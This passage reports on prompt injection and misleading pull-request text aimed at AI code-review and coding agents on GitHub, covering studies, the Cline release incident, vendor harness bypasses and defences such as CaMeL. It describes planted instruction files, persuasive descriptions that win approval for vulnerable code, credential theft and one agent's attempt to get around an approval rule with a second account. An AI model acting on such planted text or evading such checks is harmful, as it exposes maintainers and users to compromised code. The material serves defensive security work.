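Misleading a review was also easier than stealing credentials in the main GitInject experiment. It worked in five of six combinations of attack and workflow, compared with five of ten for credential theft. The numbers are small, and each success means only that the attack worked on at least one tested model. But the difference makes sense, because an attacker can mislead a review just by influencing what the model writes, while stealing a credential requires the agent to find, read and publish it, and a sandbox or a missing tool can interrupt any of those steps.

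### Reviewers misled by descriptions and comments

The CLAUDE.md file contained an instruction for the reviewer. An attacker can also mislead a reviewer without any instruction, by describing the change dishonestly. Strictly speaking, that isn't prompt injection, and a detector that looks for planted instructions would miss it. It deserves its own entry in the threat model because it uses the same text fields and can lead to the same false verdict.

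In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) first measured how much a plain assertion affects a model's judgement. They gave six models 247 files with known vulnerabilities and 250 repaired files. One prompt was neutral, and another asserted that the file was free of a specific type of vulnerability. The table shows the share of files that each model flagged as vulnerable.

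| Model | Vulnerable files, neutral prompt | Vulnerable files, "secure" prompt | Repaired files, neutral prompt | Repaired files, "secure" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
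| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

GPT-4o mini's fall from 97.2% to 3.6% overstates how much ability it lost. With a neutral prompt, the model flagged nearly every file, repaired or not, so it had little ability to tell vulnerable files from repaired ones. The assertion mostly made it flag fewer files. The researchers also read the explanations and found that, for every model except Claude Opus 4.5, most flags on vulnerable files pointed to something other than the known flaw. About a quarter of the flags they sampled on repaired files were correct, because they pointed to a different, real bug.

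For the two Claude 4.5 models, the assertion reduced flags on repaired files more than on vulnerable ones. The models became better at telling the two apart, but they also missed more real flaws than they did without it. A maintainer tired of false alarms might prefer the biased reviewer.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested complete review systems on private copies of 20 real projects. One system used Claude Code and the other was CodeRabbit, a popular commercial reviewer. Each of 33 pull requests undid the fix for a known vulnerability. When the pull requests had only a bare description, the systems rejected 29 of them. A bug in CodeRabbit caused three of the four acceptances, and the researchers reported it to the company.

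Crude claims that the code was correct or written by an expert made almost no difference across 264 tests, and sometimes backfired by making the reviewer suspicious. Persuasive descriptions tailored to each change worked much better. The first attempt got 15 of the 33 changes approved, and further revisions raised the total to 32. Each attempt cost less than $2 on average. On resubmission, Claude Code approved the successful versions 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%.

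With all descriptions and comments removed, the reviewers passed only the four changes that had also passed with a bare description. They could detect the flaws in the other 28, but had approved those changes because of what the author wrote in the descriptions and comments.

*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reviewing agents on 1,062 pull requests that reintroduced known vulnerabilities, using 15 styles of misleading description. The agents often caught false claims that they could check against the change itself, such as a claim to have added tests when the change contained none. They did worse when the claim depended on something they couldn't see. Five of the eight rejected fewer than 35% of the changes when the description claimed that somebody had already approved them. GLM-5, a stronger model from Zhipu AI, also did worst on this kind of claim. When the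 changes that it wrongly approved because of such a claim came with other descriptions, it rejected more than 80% of them.

These rates don't estimate how often reviewers fail on ordinary pull requests. Melo and colleagues kept a pull request only if Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 nano had already approved it, then reported results for both models, so the selection partly explains those two models' low scores. The review prompt also didn't mention security. The comparisons between descriptions are still useful, particularly where one model reversed its verdict on identical code.

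The strongest reviewers, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rejected most of the changes under every style the researchers highlight, but not always because of the security problem. For one common type of memory error, Opus 4.7 gave that reason in only 30% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in 20%. Their reviews often pointed out a programming mistake without explaining how someone could exploit it, so a maintainer might have treated it as a minor bug.

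The misleading text can also sit inside the code. *ALIBI* (2026) tested code comments, which don't affect what a program does, against four vulnerability detectors and found that the comments could hide deliberately planted flaws. But *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that against newer reviewers running Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, misleading text and comments worked far less often than changes to the vulnerable code itself, so a reviewer that ignores everything the author says about a change can still approve a bad one.

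### Why a false verdict is hard to notice

A program can search comments for strings that look like keys, and the owner can cancel a leaked key once somebody notices it. A misled review is harder to detect because the log shows the agent reading a pull request and posting a comment, as the maintainer intended. Isbarov and colleagues point out that this attack succeeds when the reviewer misses a problem, so a permission system has no forbidden action to block.

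A review can lack a finding even without an attack. The code may be sound, or the reviewer may have missed the flaw on its own. The researchers could distinguish these cases from an attack because they had planted the flaw themselves and had a second review for comparison. The calendar library's maintainer has only one review and doesn't know what it should have contained.

Suppose 100 of every 10,000 pull requests contain a serious flaw, and the reviewer flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones. The reviewer then gives clean reviews to 10 flawed pull requests and 7,920 sound ones. About 1 in 800 pull requests with a clean review is therefore flawed, down from 1 in 100 before review.

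If every flawed change comes from an attacker whose text cuts the reviewer's detection rate to 10%, then 90 flawed changes and the same 7,920 sound ones get clean reviews. The chance that a change with a clean review is flawed rises to about 1 in 89, slightly higher than for a change that nobody has reviewed. The maintainer couldn't discover the problem by checking the reviewer's record on honest contributors' pull requests, because that record would be the same as before.

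## How the risk grows when a reviewing agent can write

A misleading comment does no damage to the code until somebody acts on it, so a sceptical maintainer can still stop the attack. But an agent with write access can change things that others rely on, such as code, approvals, release files or settings. Its harness can then turn the model's mistake into a change in the project before anyone has read it.

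### From labels to releases

The table goes through six permissions that the calendar library's maintainer might give the agent, roughly from least to most dangerous.

| Permission | What an outsider who steers the agent gains | Can the maintainer undo it? | Who else does it affect? | Will a later run read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label issues and pull requests | A way to hide an urgent report, or to start a job that a label triggers | The label, yes, but not what the job has already done | People waiting for an answer | Yes, if jobs select their work by label |
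| Approve pull requests | A vote towards merging a bad change | Yes, until somebody merges the change | Maintainers who rely on the approval | Yes, if a job merges approved changes |
| Push to a branch | Code on one of the project's own branches, plus any jobs that the push starts | Deleting the branch is easy, but the jobs may already have run | Anyone who works from that branch | Yes, if an agent continues the work there |
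| Merge | Code in the library's main version | A later change can reverse it, but not in copies people have already taken | All contributors, and anyone who builds from the main branch | Yes, whenever an agent opens the changed files |
| Change workflow or agent instruction files | Influence over what later jobs do and which credentials they receive | Yes, but somebody has to check every run since the change | Everyone whose contributions those jobs handle | Yes, as settings or instructions |
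| Publish a release | Code on users' machines | The maintainer can withdraw the release but can't uninstall it | Users, and projects that depend on the library | Yes, if a job installs the latest release |

The GitHub permission that lets a job label issues also lets it edit and delete them. RyotaK, a researcher at the security firm GMO Flatt Security, points this out in *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026), objecting to documentation for Anthropic's GitHub action that gave issue labelling as an example of a job with "extremely limited permissions". An outsider who steered such a job could change the text of a maintainer's issue, and another agent might then read the altered text as the maintainer's. Anthropic has since made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the job was triggered.

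Labels can matter even when nobody edits an issue, because some projects use them to start an agent. When a maintainer adds the label, an agent with permission to push code begins work. Anthropic's action checks that whoever added the label has write access, and it leaves out comments posted after the label was added. Jha, in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, reports that the two checks could refer to different events. A collaborator who could only comment and manage labels was therefore able to move the cutoff and get a later comment into a run that a maintainer had authorised.

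In the test by Jha's firm, CodeAnt AI, the maintainer had asked the agent to copy a release approval from the discussion into a file. The agent copied the value from the collaborator's comment, then committed and pushed it. The comment contained only that value and no instructions, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped. The firm ran the action's real code with simulated GitHub responses and a local repository, not in a live workflow. Anthropic still validated the report and rated the flaw High. Jha knew of no confirmed fix as of 24 August 2026.

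The effect of an approval depends on the project's merge rules. If the calendar library requires one approval and the agent's counts, an outsider who steers the agent can satisfy the rule alone. If the agent's approval doesn't count, the same attack produces a misleading review that a maintainer may believe.

GitHub treats code that an agent pushes to a branch in the project's own repository differently from code that arrives from a fork. It withholds the repository's secrets from jobs that run in the ordinary way on pull requests from forks, as Isbarov and colleagues note. Such a branch doesn't carry the same warning that a stranger may have written the code. If the agent wrote the code because of a stranger's issue, the project's records will show a trusted account as the author.

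Workflow files have their own row in the table because they determine which jobs run, when they run and which credentials they receive. An agent that can change them may be able to get permissions that nobody gave it directly. The GitHub app that Anthropic's action uses has write access by default to code, issues, pull requests, discussions and workflow files. A maintainer who installed it only to answer questions about the code may therefore have granted most of the permissions in the table without considering each one.

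### The agent as author and approver

Many projects require somebody other than the author to approve a change, because a second person is less likely to share the author's mistakes or bad intentions. Suppose the calendar library's agent fixes reported bugs and approves pull requests. A stranger files an issue that misleads the agent into writing a faulty change, and another run of the same agent reviews it. The project's history shows an author and an approver, but the stranger may have influenced both.

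Suppose planted text gets the agent to write a bad change in one attempt out of 50, and an independent reviewer would miss that change one time in ten. Then one attempt in 500 gets through. If the reviewer fails every time the agent does, one attempt in 50 gets through, the same as with no review.

The true figure for most projects is probably between these. The second run starts with a fresh prompt and may never receive the original issue, in which case it could well catch the fault. But if the first run quotes the issue in its pull request description, the planted text also reaches the reviewer, now from the project's own agent. To judge how independent the two runs are, a maintainer should start by comparing their inputs.

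Using a different company's model as the approver may help less than it seems. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attacks that beat the most resistant model often worked on the others too. Those attacks targeted agents carrying out tasks, so the result doesn't directly apply to reviewers, but it is still a good reason not to multiply two models' failure rates as if they were independent.

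A rule that only compares account names can't detect this problem either. An agent may also be able to get around the rule, as the agent in the AI Security Institute's test tried to do with its second account.

Some projects merge changes automatically once the tests pass. If the reviewing agent can edit the tests as well as the code, it controls both the change and the check on it, even without permission to approve anything.

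### What one run writes, a later run may trust

A misled run can directly influence the next one only if it writes something. With write access, it can leave text behind, and a later run may treat that text as more authoritative than it was when it arrived.

Elad Meged of Novee Security found this problem in OpenAI's own Codex repository. A workflow there ran Codex twice in the same working folder, with more privileges the second time. An attacker could get the first pass to write instructions into the agent instruction file, AGENTS.md, and the second pass then loaded them as trusted guidance. Witts (2026) describes the findings in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, and Meged presented them in full at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026.

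OpenAI responded by splitting the workflow into isolated jobs. It also documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input, according to Underhill (2026) in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*. The researchers warned that other organisations with similar workflows may still have the problem.

Each half of that workflow made sense on its own, since agents often need to write files and should normally follow the project's instruction file. The mistake was to let the first pass write something that the second would treat as coming from the project. Developers can't rely on the model to notice planted instruction files, since most of the models in GitInject obeyed them.

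Persistence also limits fixes aimed at unmerged pull requests. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, covers a related flaw in Anthropic's GitHub action. Since version 1.0.74, the action restores the agent's settings and its list of connected tools from the branch that the pull request would merge into, so a stranger's unmerged settings no longer take effect. But the fix treats the main branch as trusted, so an agent that can merge a change to those files can influence every later run that loads them. Isbarov and colleagues note a similar limit on filters that check who opened a pull request, which don't affect a hostile instruction file once it is merged.

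Software other than the agent can also write to the agent's instruction file. In a demonstration by NVIDIA, a malicious package in a small project could overwrite AGENTS.md and so give instructions to Codex, which a developer had only asked to change a greeting. The attacker's code was already running in the build environment, so someone who can only file an issue could not use this attack. A threat model should still cover everything that can write to the instruction file, including installed packages.

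How long planted text lasts depends on where it ends up. A file in a temporary working folder disappears with the runner unless another job picks it up first. A comment lasts as long as the discussion, and text in a merged instruction file can affect every run until somebody removes it. A maintainer cleaning up after an attack should therefore check everything the misled run wrote, because reverting the bad code is of little use if the instructions that produced it are still in the repository.

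### Granted permission and actual reach

A maintainer who reads a workflow's permissions can still underestimate what the agent can affect, because the permissions on the repository token don't limit the other credentials the runner may hold. Microsoft notes that, depending on the configuration, these may include cloud credentials, package publishing tokens and keys for other companies' services.

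An agent's output can also reach a more powerful program. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), which examined 1,033 AI-assisted actions, calls this pattern Prompt-to-Script. The outsider's text influences the agent's answer, which a later script uses. For example, an agent might only be allowed to suggest a version number, while the script that receives it can publish a release. The threat model has to include what the script does with an unexpected answer.

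Cline's unauthorised release in February 2026 is the clearest public example of how an agent can affect more than its permissions cover. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the maintainers added the issue-sorting job in December 2025. Its agent could read the repository, write to issues and run shell commands on the runner, but it could not push code or publish releases.

Those limits held, but they didn't cover files the job shared with other jobs. GitHub lets jobs cache files so that they don't have to download the same packages every time. The issue-sorting job and Cline's nightly release job had access to the same cache, and Willison (2026) explains that both used the same name for their folder of installed packages. Someone who controlled the issue-sorting job could therefore tamper with files that would be loaded by the release job, which did have publishing credentials.

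The cache connected the job to everyone who installed Cline's command-line tool. If Cline's maintainers had based their threat model only on the job's listed permissions, they would have missed that connection, and the worst result would have looked like vandalised issues.

Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, but Cline did not address it until he published his findings on 9 February. Cline then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and started replacing its credentials. It deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes the command-line tool, and left the exposed one active. Cline had checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens.

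On 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the tool. Apart from the version number, the only change was an added step that installed OpenClaw, the personal assistant. Cline published a corrected version and revoked the token about eight hours later. Cline found no unauthorised changes to its source code and no other unauthorised releases, and its editor extensions were unaffected.

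The tool had around 90,000 weekly downloads, according to a report by the security firm Socket listed in the AI Incident Database. At an even rate, about 4,300 downloads would have fallen within those eight hours. The number of people affected may have been quite different, since automated systems also download packages. Cline rated the actual impact as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but the attacker could have added something much worse to the same release.

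SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the attacker obtained the token. The attacker probably went through the issue-sorting agent, which Khan had shown could expose the credentials. The failed token replacement matters just as much, because if Cline had revoked the right token on 9 February, nobody could have used it eight days later.

Cline made several changes afterwards:

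- It removed the issue-sorting agent and said that any future automation of this kind would be read-only, with no shell access.
- Jobs that handle publishing credentials no longer use the cache.
- It stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and each release now carries a cryptographic record of the job and source code that produced it.
- When it replaces a credential, it now tests the old one directly instead of relying on a management page.

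### What Novee found in the vendors' own repositories

Cline had given its agent unrestricted shell access, but tighter limits on commands might not have been enough. Meged's other findings suggest that such limits are hard to get right. Meged tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in their vendors' own repositories with the default configurations, so the vendors could not blame careless users. Each test started with text in a public GitHub issue.

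| Agent | What the harness was supposed to prevent | What Meged achieved | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Dangerous commands, using 23 separate security checks | Ran code on the runner and took credentials | Anthropic released several patches and assigned a CVE number |
| Gemini CLI | Access to secrets by the commands the agent ran | Took credentials that could have led to tampering with the software | Google changed how the agent decides what to trust when nobody is present |
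| Codex | The vendor's workflow had no barrier between its two passes | Planted instructions that the more privileged pass loaded | OpenAI isolated the jobs from each other |

Anthropic had to fix the problem more than once. In the first flaw, the security checks treated part of a command as harmless text, but the program that received it used that text as the location of a program to run. Anthropic then removed the agent's shell access, but Meged got secrets out through read commands that the harness approved automatically. A third route used a website that the agent was allowed to contact. Witts reports that the vendors have patched all the vulnerabilities.

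Google rated the severity of its flaw 10 out of 10. The agent's commands could read secrets from the program that had started them. Isbarov and colleagues exploited the same weakness in their tests.

These were demonstrations, and PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* reports that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation at the time of the disclosure. But they are strong evidence against assuming that a vendor's defaults are safe, because the vendors knew their own products well and had good reason to protect these repositories. Meged explains that when you deploy an agent, "you inherit every assumption that the developer made for ...".

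### Who can start the agent

A project can reduce its exposure by letting only trusted people start an agent that can write. Anthropic's GitHub action does this by default, accepting only users who have write access to the repository. In January 2026, RyotaK found an exception in this check that let strangers pass it.

The exception was for GitHub Apps, which are programs with their own identity on GitHub. The action let any app start a job, apparently because a repository's administrators normally choose which apps to install. But anyone can create an app, and it can open an issue on a public repository without being installed there. A stranger could therefore use one to start a job meant only for trusted people. The flaw affected only one of the action's two modes, because the other also checked that the account belonged to a person.

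The action's permissions determined how much damage an attack could do. Once a job started, text planted in the issue could lead the agent to leak credentials that gave write access to the repository, including its code and workflow files. RyotaK demonstrated the flaw with a harmless test commit.

Anthropic's repository for the action itself used a similar job. An attacker who took over that job could have changed the action's code, and the change would have spread to projects that use the action. Isbarov and colleagues found roughly 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to the action in September 2026, though some may belong to inactive projects or pin an older version.

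Anthropic fixed the check on 16 January, four days after RyotaK's report, by requiring a human account in both modes. The Hacker News (2026) reports that hardening continued through the spring, and that version 1.0.94 contains all the fixes. Anthropic rated the vulnerabilities 7.8 out of 10 and paid RyotaK a total of $4,800.

RyotaK also reported that, even without a flaw in the check, Anthropic's published example of an issue-sorting workflow used a setting that let any GitHub user start the agent. Many projects copied the example. The job's results, which could include a stolen credential, appeared by default on a public page. Anthropic turned that page off by default and closed several other attack routes. According to RyotaK, attackers had exploited variants of this configuration before the article came out in June, and the article's timeline lists the Cline incident as one case.

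Before January 2026, the line "only maintainers can start the agent" would have been false in a threat model for the calendar library, though reasonable to include because it matched the documentation. A maintainer can't be expected to find a flaw in that check alone, but can ask what would happen if the check failed. If a stranger could then take over the repository, the agent probably has more write access than a single check should protect.

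### A release tag that moved only for the owner

It is also possible to overestimate the risk, because a platform's rules can stop an attack that looks serious. In one such attack from GitInject, text planted in a log led an agent that repaired failed builds to move a release label. Isbarov and colleagues got the idea by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest ways in which AI workflows might fail.

An agent with write access could put a project's users at risk. Projects often mark a release with a tag, a name that points to one exact version of the code, and other developers may set their software to use whatever the tag points to. If text planted in a log led the agent to move the tag, those developers would receive different code under the same version number.

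In all five runs from the repository owner's account, the agent moved the tag, and the new code also contained a security weakness. Judged by those runs alone, the job would have been one of the most serious cases in the study.

The job never started, however, when the pull request came from an outsider's fork. The workflow ran the agent only if GitHub's record of the failed build listed an associated pull request, and GitHub leaves that list empty for forks. The model never received the planted text, so the text's quality and the model's resistance made no difference. Isbarov and colleagues dropped the case from their main results because their study was about attackers who can't push to the repository.

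A maintainer who suspects a similar problem should test it in a disposable copy of the project, using an account with no special access. If the job doesn't start, the maintainer can exclude outsiders from that entry, but not contributors who can push to the repository. The entry should also say which rule blocked the job and when somebody last tested it. The condition in this workflow may not have been written for security, so a later edit could remove the protection without anyone realising it was there.

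## Safeguards, what they stop and what they cost

Before a run, a project can restrict who starts the agent and which files the harness loads. During the run, isolation limits what a misled agent can reach. Afterwards, ordinary software or a person can check the agent's output before it takes effect. Safeguards that use training or classifiers depend on a model judging text correctly, so they are least reliable when an attacker writes the text.

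### What stopped the GitInject attacks

Isbarov and colleagues tested seven sets of safeguards against the nine GitInject attacks that arrive through pull requests. Four of these attacks steal a credential, four mislead a review and one runs up the owner's bill. The researchers also gave the agents five ordinary tasks, such as finding a gap in the tests or noticing documentation that no longer matched the code, to measure how much useful work each set of safeguards prevented. They ran every attack and task five times.

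| Safeguard | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 5 | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | Everything |
| Not storing the checkout credential | 6 | 5 | Four misled reviews, theft of Google's model key, the inflated bill |
| Restricting the agent's tools | 5 | 4 | Four misled reviews, the inflated bill |
| Removing Markdown files from the fetched copy | 3 | 4 | One theft and one misled review through the pull request description, the inflated bill |
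| Author filter | 0 | 4 | Nothing in this test |
| Advice-only permissions | 9 | 4 | Everything, although the agent could not merge |
| Credential setting, restricted tools and no Markdown | 2 | 4 | One misled review through the description, the inflated bill |
| The same three plus the author filter | 0 | 3 | Nothing in this test |

The credential setting is the easiest to recommend. One line in the workflow file (`persist-credentials: false`) stops GitHub's standard file-fetching step from leaving the repository token on the runner's disk. The setting stopped three of the four credential thefts without causing any ordinary tasks to fail. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses the step, even if no AI agent runs there.

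The recommended baseline for projects that automatically review outsiders' pull requests combines this setting with restricted tools and no Markdown files. Restricting the tools made one of the five tasks fail because it needed shell commands, and removing Markdown also made one fail. Four tasks still succeeded with the full combination, so the two measures probably broke the same task.

These counts are coarse, since one lost task is a fifth of the total. The researchers also chose both the attacks and the tasks, so the table doesn't estimate how many real attacks each safeguard would stop.

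Only the author filter stopped the attack meant to run up the owner's bill, because a model has to process a long description before it can refuse. Refusing cost the owner $0.32, compared with $1.11 for complying. A workflow can reject very long input before it calls the model, but this would also block some large, legitimate pull requests.

### Before the model runs

On its own, the author filter stopped all nine attacks and caused one task to fail. But all nine attacks came from accounts outside the trusted list, so the filter was almost certain to stop them.

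The filter also disrupts a project with many outside contributors more than the table shows. If strangers submit most of the calendar library's pull requests, most of those requests would get no automatic review. Adding the other three safeguards to the filter caused one more task to fail and stopped no further attacks. They could still be worth having against attacks through trusted accounts or merged files, which this test did not cover.

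GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product that Noma attacked in GitLost, has a similar restriction by default. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, a workflow started by a pull request doesn't run for forks unless the maintainer allows them.

If a project requires a maintainer to approve each run triggered by an outsider, withholding approval stops all nine attacks because the agent never starts. Isbarov and colleagues point out that granting approval leaves the project fully exposed again, since approval doesn't remove malicious text from the contribution or limit what the agent can do.

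A project can instead let the agent run but control which files the harness loads. Removing Markdown files stops attacks through CLAUDE.md and similar files but would miss instructions in other formats. It also removes the project's own guidance and any documentation that the pull request changes. A more complete rule would exclude every file that configures the agent from the copy of an unmerged change. The harness could then load the project's guidance from the main branch.

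### Around the model

The theft that worked despite the credential setting took Google's model key from another program on the same runner. Restricting the agent's tools blocked the commands used in the test, though Isbarov and colleagues don't claim that it blocks every other way to get the key. Keeping the key where the agent cannot reach it would be safer.

According to *Under the hood* (2026), GitHub's engineers designed Agentic Workflows on the assumption that the agent will try to read, change and send things it shouldn't. They run it in a container, an isolated environment with its own view of files and the network. The container holds neither the model key nor the GitHub credential. The agent's requests to the model go through a separate program that adds the key, and another program handles its requests to GitHub. A firewall limits which websites the agent can contact.

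GitHub acknowledges that keeping secrets from an agent makes useful work harder. Coding agents need compilers, scripts and much else already on the runner. Reinstalling all of it inside the container would have duplicated existing setup and required the firewall to allow more websites. GitHub instead gives the agent read-only access to the runner's files and covers selected folders with empty ones. The agent could presumably still read a secret in a folder that nobody thought to cover.

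### After the model

GitHub also separates the agent that reads from the job that writes. The agent has read-only permissions, so it can't post a comment or open a pull request itself. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the agent outputs a structured request, and a separate job with its own permissions carries it out.

Before anything is published, ordinary software checks that the agent has requested only the types and number of writes the workflow's author allows, such as three pull requests per run. The software also removes secrets and unwanted links from the text. With these limits, planted text can't make the agent push directly to the main branch, even if it completely misleads the model.

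The agent can still request any write that the workflow allows. In GitLost, it was allowed to comment, and the private file it leaked didn't have to contain anything that looked like a password. Removing the agent's access to private repositories would have stopped the leak, but limiting the type and number of its comments would not.

The separation adds a job to each run and delays every write until the agent has finished. SSW's *Chain agentic workflows together*, a guide from a software consultancy, explains that if a step depends on the result of an earlier write, the developer has to put it in a second workflow. That workflow may then read text that a stranger influenced through the first.

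GitHub also lets developers give workflows direct write permissions or add custom jobs, which it describes as separate trust boundaries. So a maintainer can't assume that every workflow built with the product separates reading from writing.

Advice-only permissions let the agent comment on a pull request but not merge it, so a misled agent can't put bad code into the main branch on its own. Yet in the GitInject test, all nine attacks still reached their original goals. The agent leaked credentials, and in four attacks it failed to report the flaw.

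Limiting the agent's permissions doesn't stop a false verdict, because the verdict is an ordinary comment and permissions don't check whether comments are true. An agent that can only give advice leaves the maintainer a chance to catch the mistake, but this helps little if the maintainer merges whatever the agent recommends. For projects that must accept outside pull requests, Isbarov and colleagues suggest that a person review the changes the agent approved.

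### Designs for a model that has been deceived

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that an attacker may succeed in misleading the model. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. They propose building agents for narrower jobs instead. Once such an agent has read untrusted text, its design should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

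They describe six patterns. The last column gives the main thing a developer gives up with each.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | A hostile request can lead to the wrong pick | The agent can't respond to what it finds |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email | The agent can't add a step later |
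| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which another step combines with the rest | Spoil the answer about its own document | Somebody has to choose the permitted answers in advance |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text without any tools | Corrupt the information that the second model extracts | The planning model never sees the text itself |
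| Code then execute | The model writes its plan as a program, which can call tools and other models | Alter the data that the program handles | The program has to anticipate every step |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's request before the model writes its final reply | Influence the steps before the removal | The reply can't take account of details in the request |

The map-reduce pattern works well for the calendar library's issue labeller. A separate model call could read each issue and return one label from a fixed list, and the harness would reject any other output. An instruction planted in one issue could get that issue mislabelled but couldn't affect the others. The maintainer would lose very little, because the labeller only needs to assign labels.

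Coding agents are harder to restrict. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare three designs for an agent that reads documentation, installs packages and pushes code:

- The agent asks the user before each sensitive action. This is tiresome, and the user may miss an attack that the agent has written into the code.
- The agent can use only trusted documentation and code when it takes sensitive actions. This is safer but greatly limits what the agent can do.
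- A second model with no tools reads the untrusted code and converts it into a formal description of the available functions, with limits such as 30 characters for a name. The researchers consider this the safest of the three, but the coding agent never gets explanations or examples.

The third design could help an agent that only needs to call someone else's code, but it doesn't suit a reviewing agent, which has to read the code to judge whether it's sound.

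### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known example of the code-then-execute pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend CaMeL, describes how the original design works. One model receives the user's request, but never the untrusted text, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts what the plan needs, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan and carries out its tool calls.

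Suppose the calendar library's maintainer asks the agent to summarise a new issue and email the summary to a colleague. The first model would plan to fetch the issue, have the second model summarise it, and send the result to the colleague's address. Planted text in the issue could distort the summary, but it couldn't add a step that opens a private file, because the first model writes the plan before the second model reads the issue.

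A fixed plan can still go wrong if the attacker controls the data it uses. If the maintainer had asked the agent to email whoever the issue named, planted text could supply the address. To handle this, CaMeL's interpreter labels every value with its source and the people who may read it, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks these labels, so it can stop a confidential document from going to an unauthorised address even if the plan includes sending an email.

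CaMeL is very effective in tests, but agents complete fewer tasks with it. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compares it with several other defences on 15 open-weight models, 13 of which have 12 billion parameters or fewer. The tasks came from AgentDojo, which covers email, banking, travel and workplace chat, so the results may not carry over exactly to code. The table shows four of the setups, and its last column counts the words and pieces of words the models processed.

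| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks, of 13,935 | Text processed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

Much of the drop in completed tasks under CaMeL in this test came from small models that couldn't write working programs. With the worst of these models, 68% of runs ended without a program that the interpreter could execute. Progent has the agent's own model write the rules for what the agent may do, and attacks got through on 14 of the 15 models. That is a good reason for a maintainer to write an agent's permissions instead of letting the agent choose them.

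CapLite, the researchers' own design, decides which writes the agent will make before the agent reads anything untrusted. It then rejects a write if the user's request doesn't state the details that determine whom or what the write affects, such as the recipient or amount. CapLite stopped every attack, but the agent completed less than half as many ordinary tasks with it as with no defence.

CaMeL reduces task success less for stronger models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On a set of industrial tasks, it reduced the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate security test based on AgentDojo, it reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted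 every attack in that test even without CaMeL, though the researchers warn that stronger attacks might succeed.

All the attacks that beat CaMeL crossed from one agent to another. The first agent treated the planted text as data, then included it in a message that the second agent took as instructions. OpenAI's Codex workflow had a similar weakness, because its second pass trusted a file that the first had written. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by sending instructions and data between agents separately. No attack succeeded after that, but performance on the industrial tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average.

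Most tasks that failed under CaMeL did so because the agent had to commit to a plan too early. Sometimes the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result. Bug fixing is often like this, since a developer may not know which file to change until a test fails. CaMeL would therefore suit a job with predictable steps, such as sending a weekly summary of new issues, better than open-ended bug fixing.

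Neither CaMeL nor CapLite protects a reviewing agent's judgement. Xu and colleagues excluded one of AgentDojo's attack goals from their attack counts because it only requires the agent to include a sentence in its final answer, and CapLite doesn't defend against that. A reviewing agent's final answer is the review itself, so planted text could still persuade the agent that a flaw was harmless, even if these designs stop it from leaking a credential or approving the wrong pull request.

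### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI takes a simpler approach in ChatGPT with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that removes many of the routes for stolen data to leave. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and personal accounts began to get it in June. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so it can't leak data by requesting an attacker's page. It also can't download files for analysis, and its deep research and agent features are off.

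These restrictions don't depend on whether the model recognises an attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed the feature, which removes one part of his lethal trifecta by limiting external communication. People who use the feature lose some of ChatGPT's most useful features, and OpenAI says most people don't need it.

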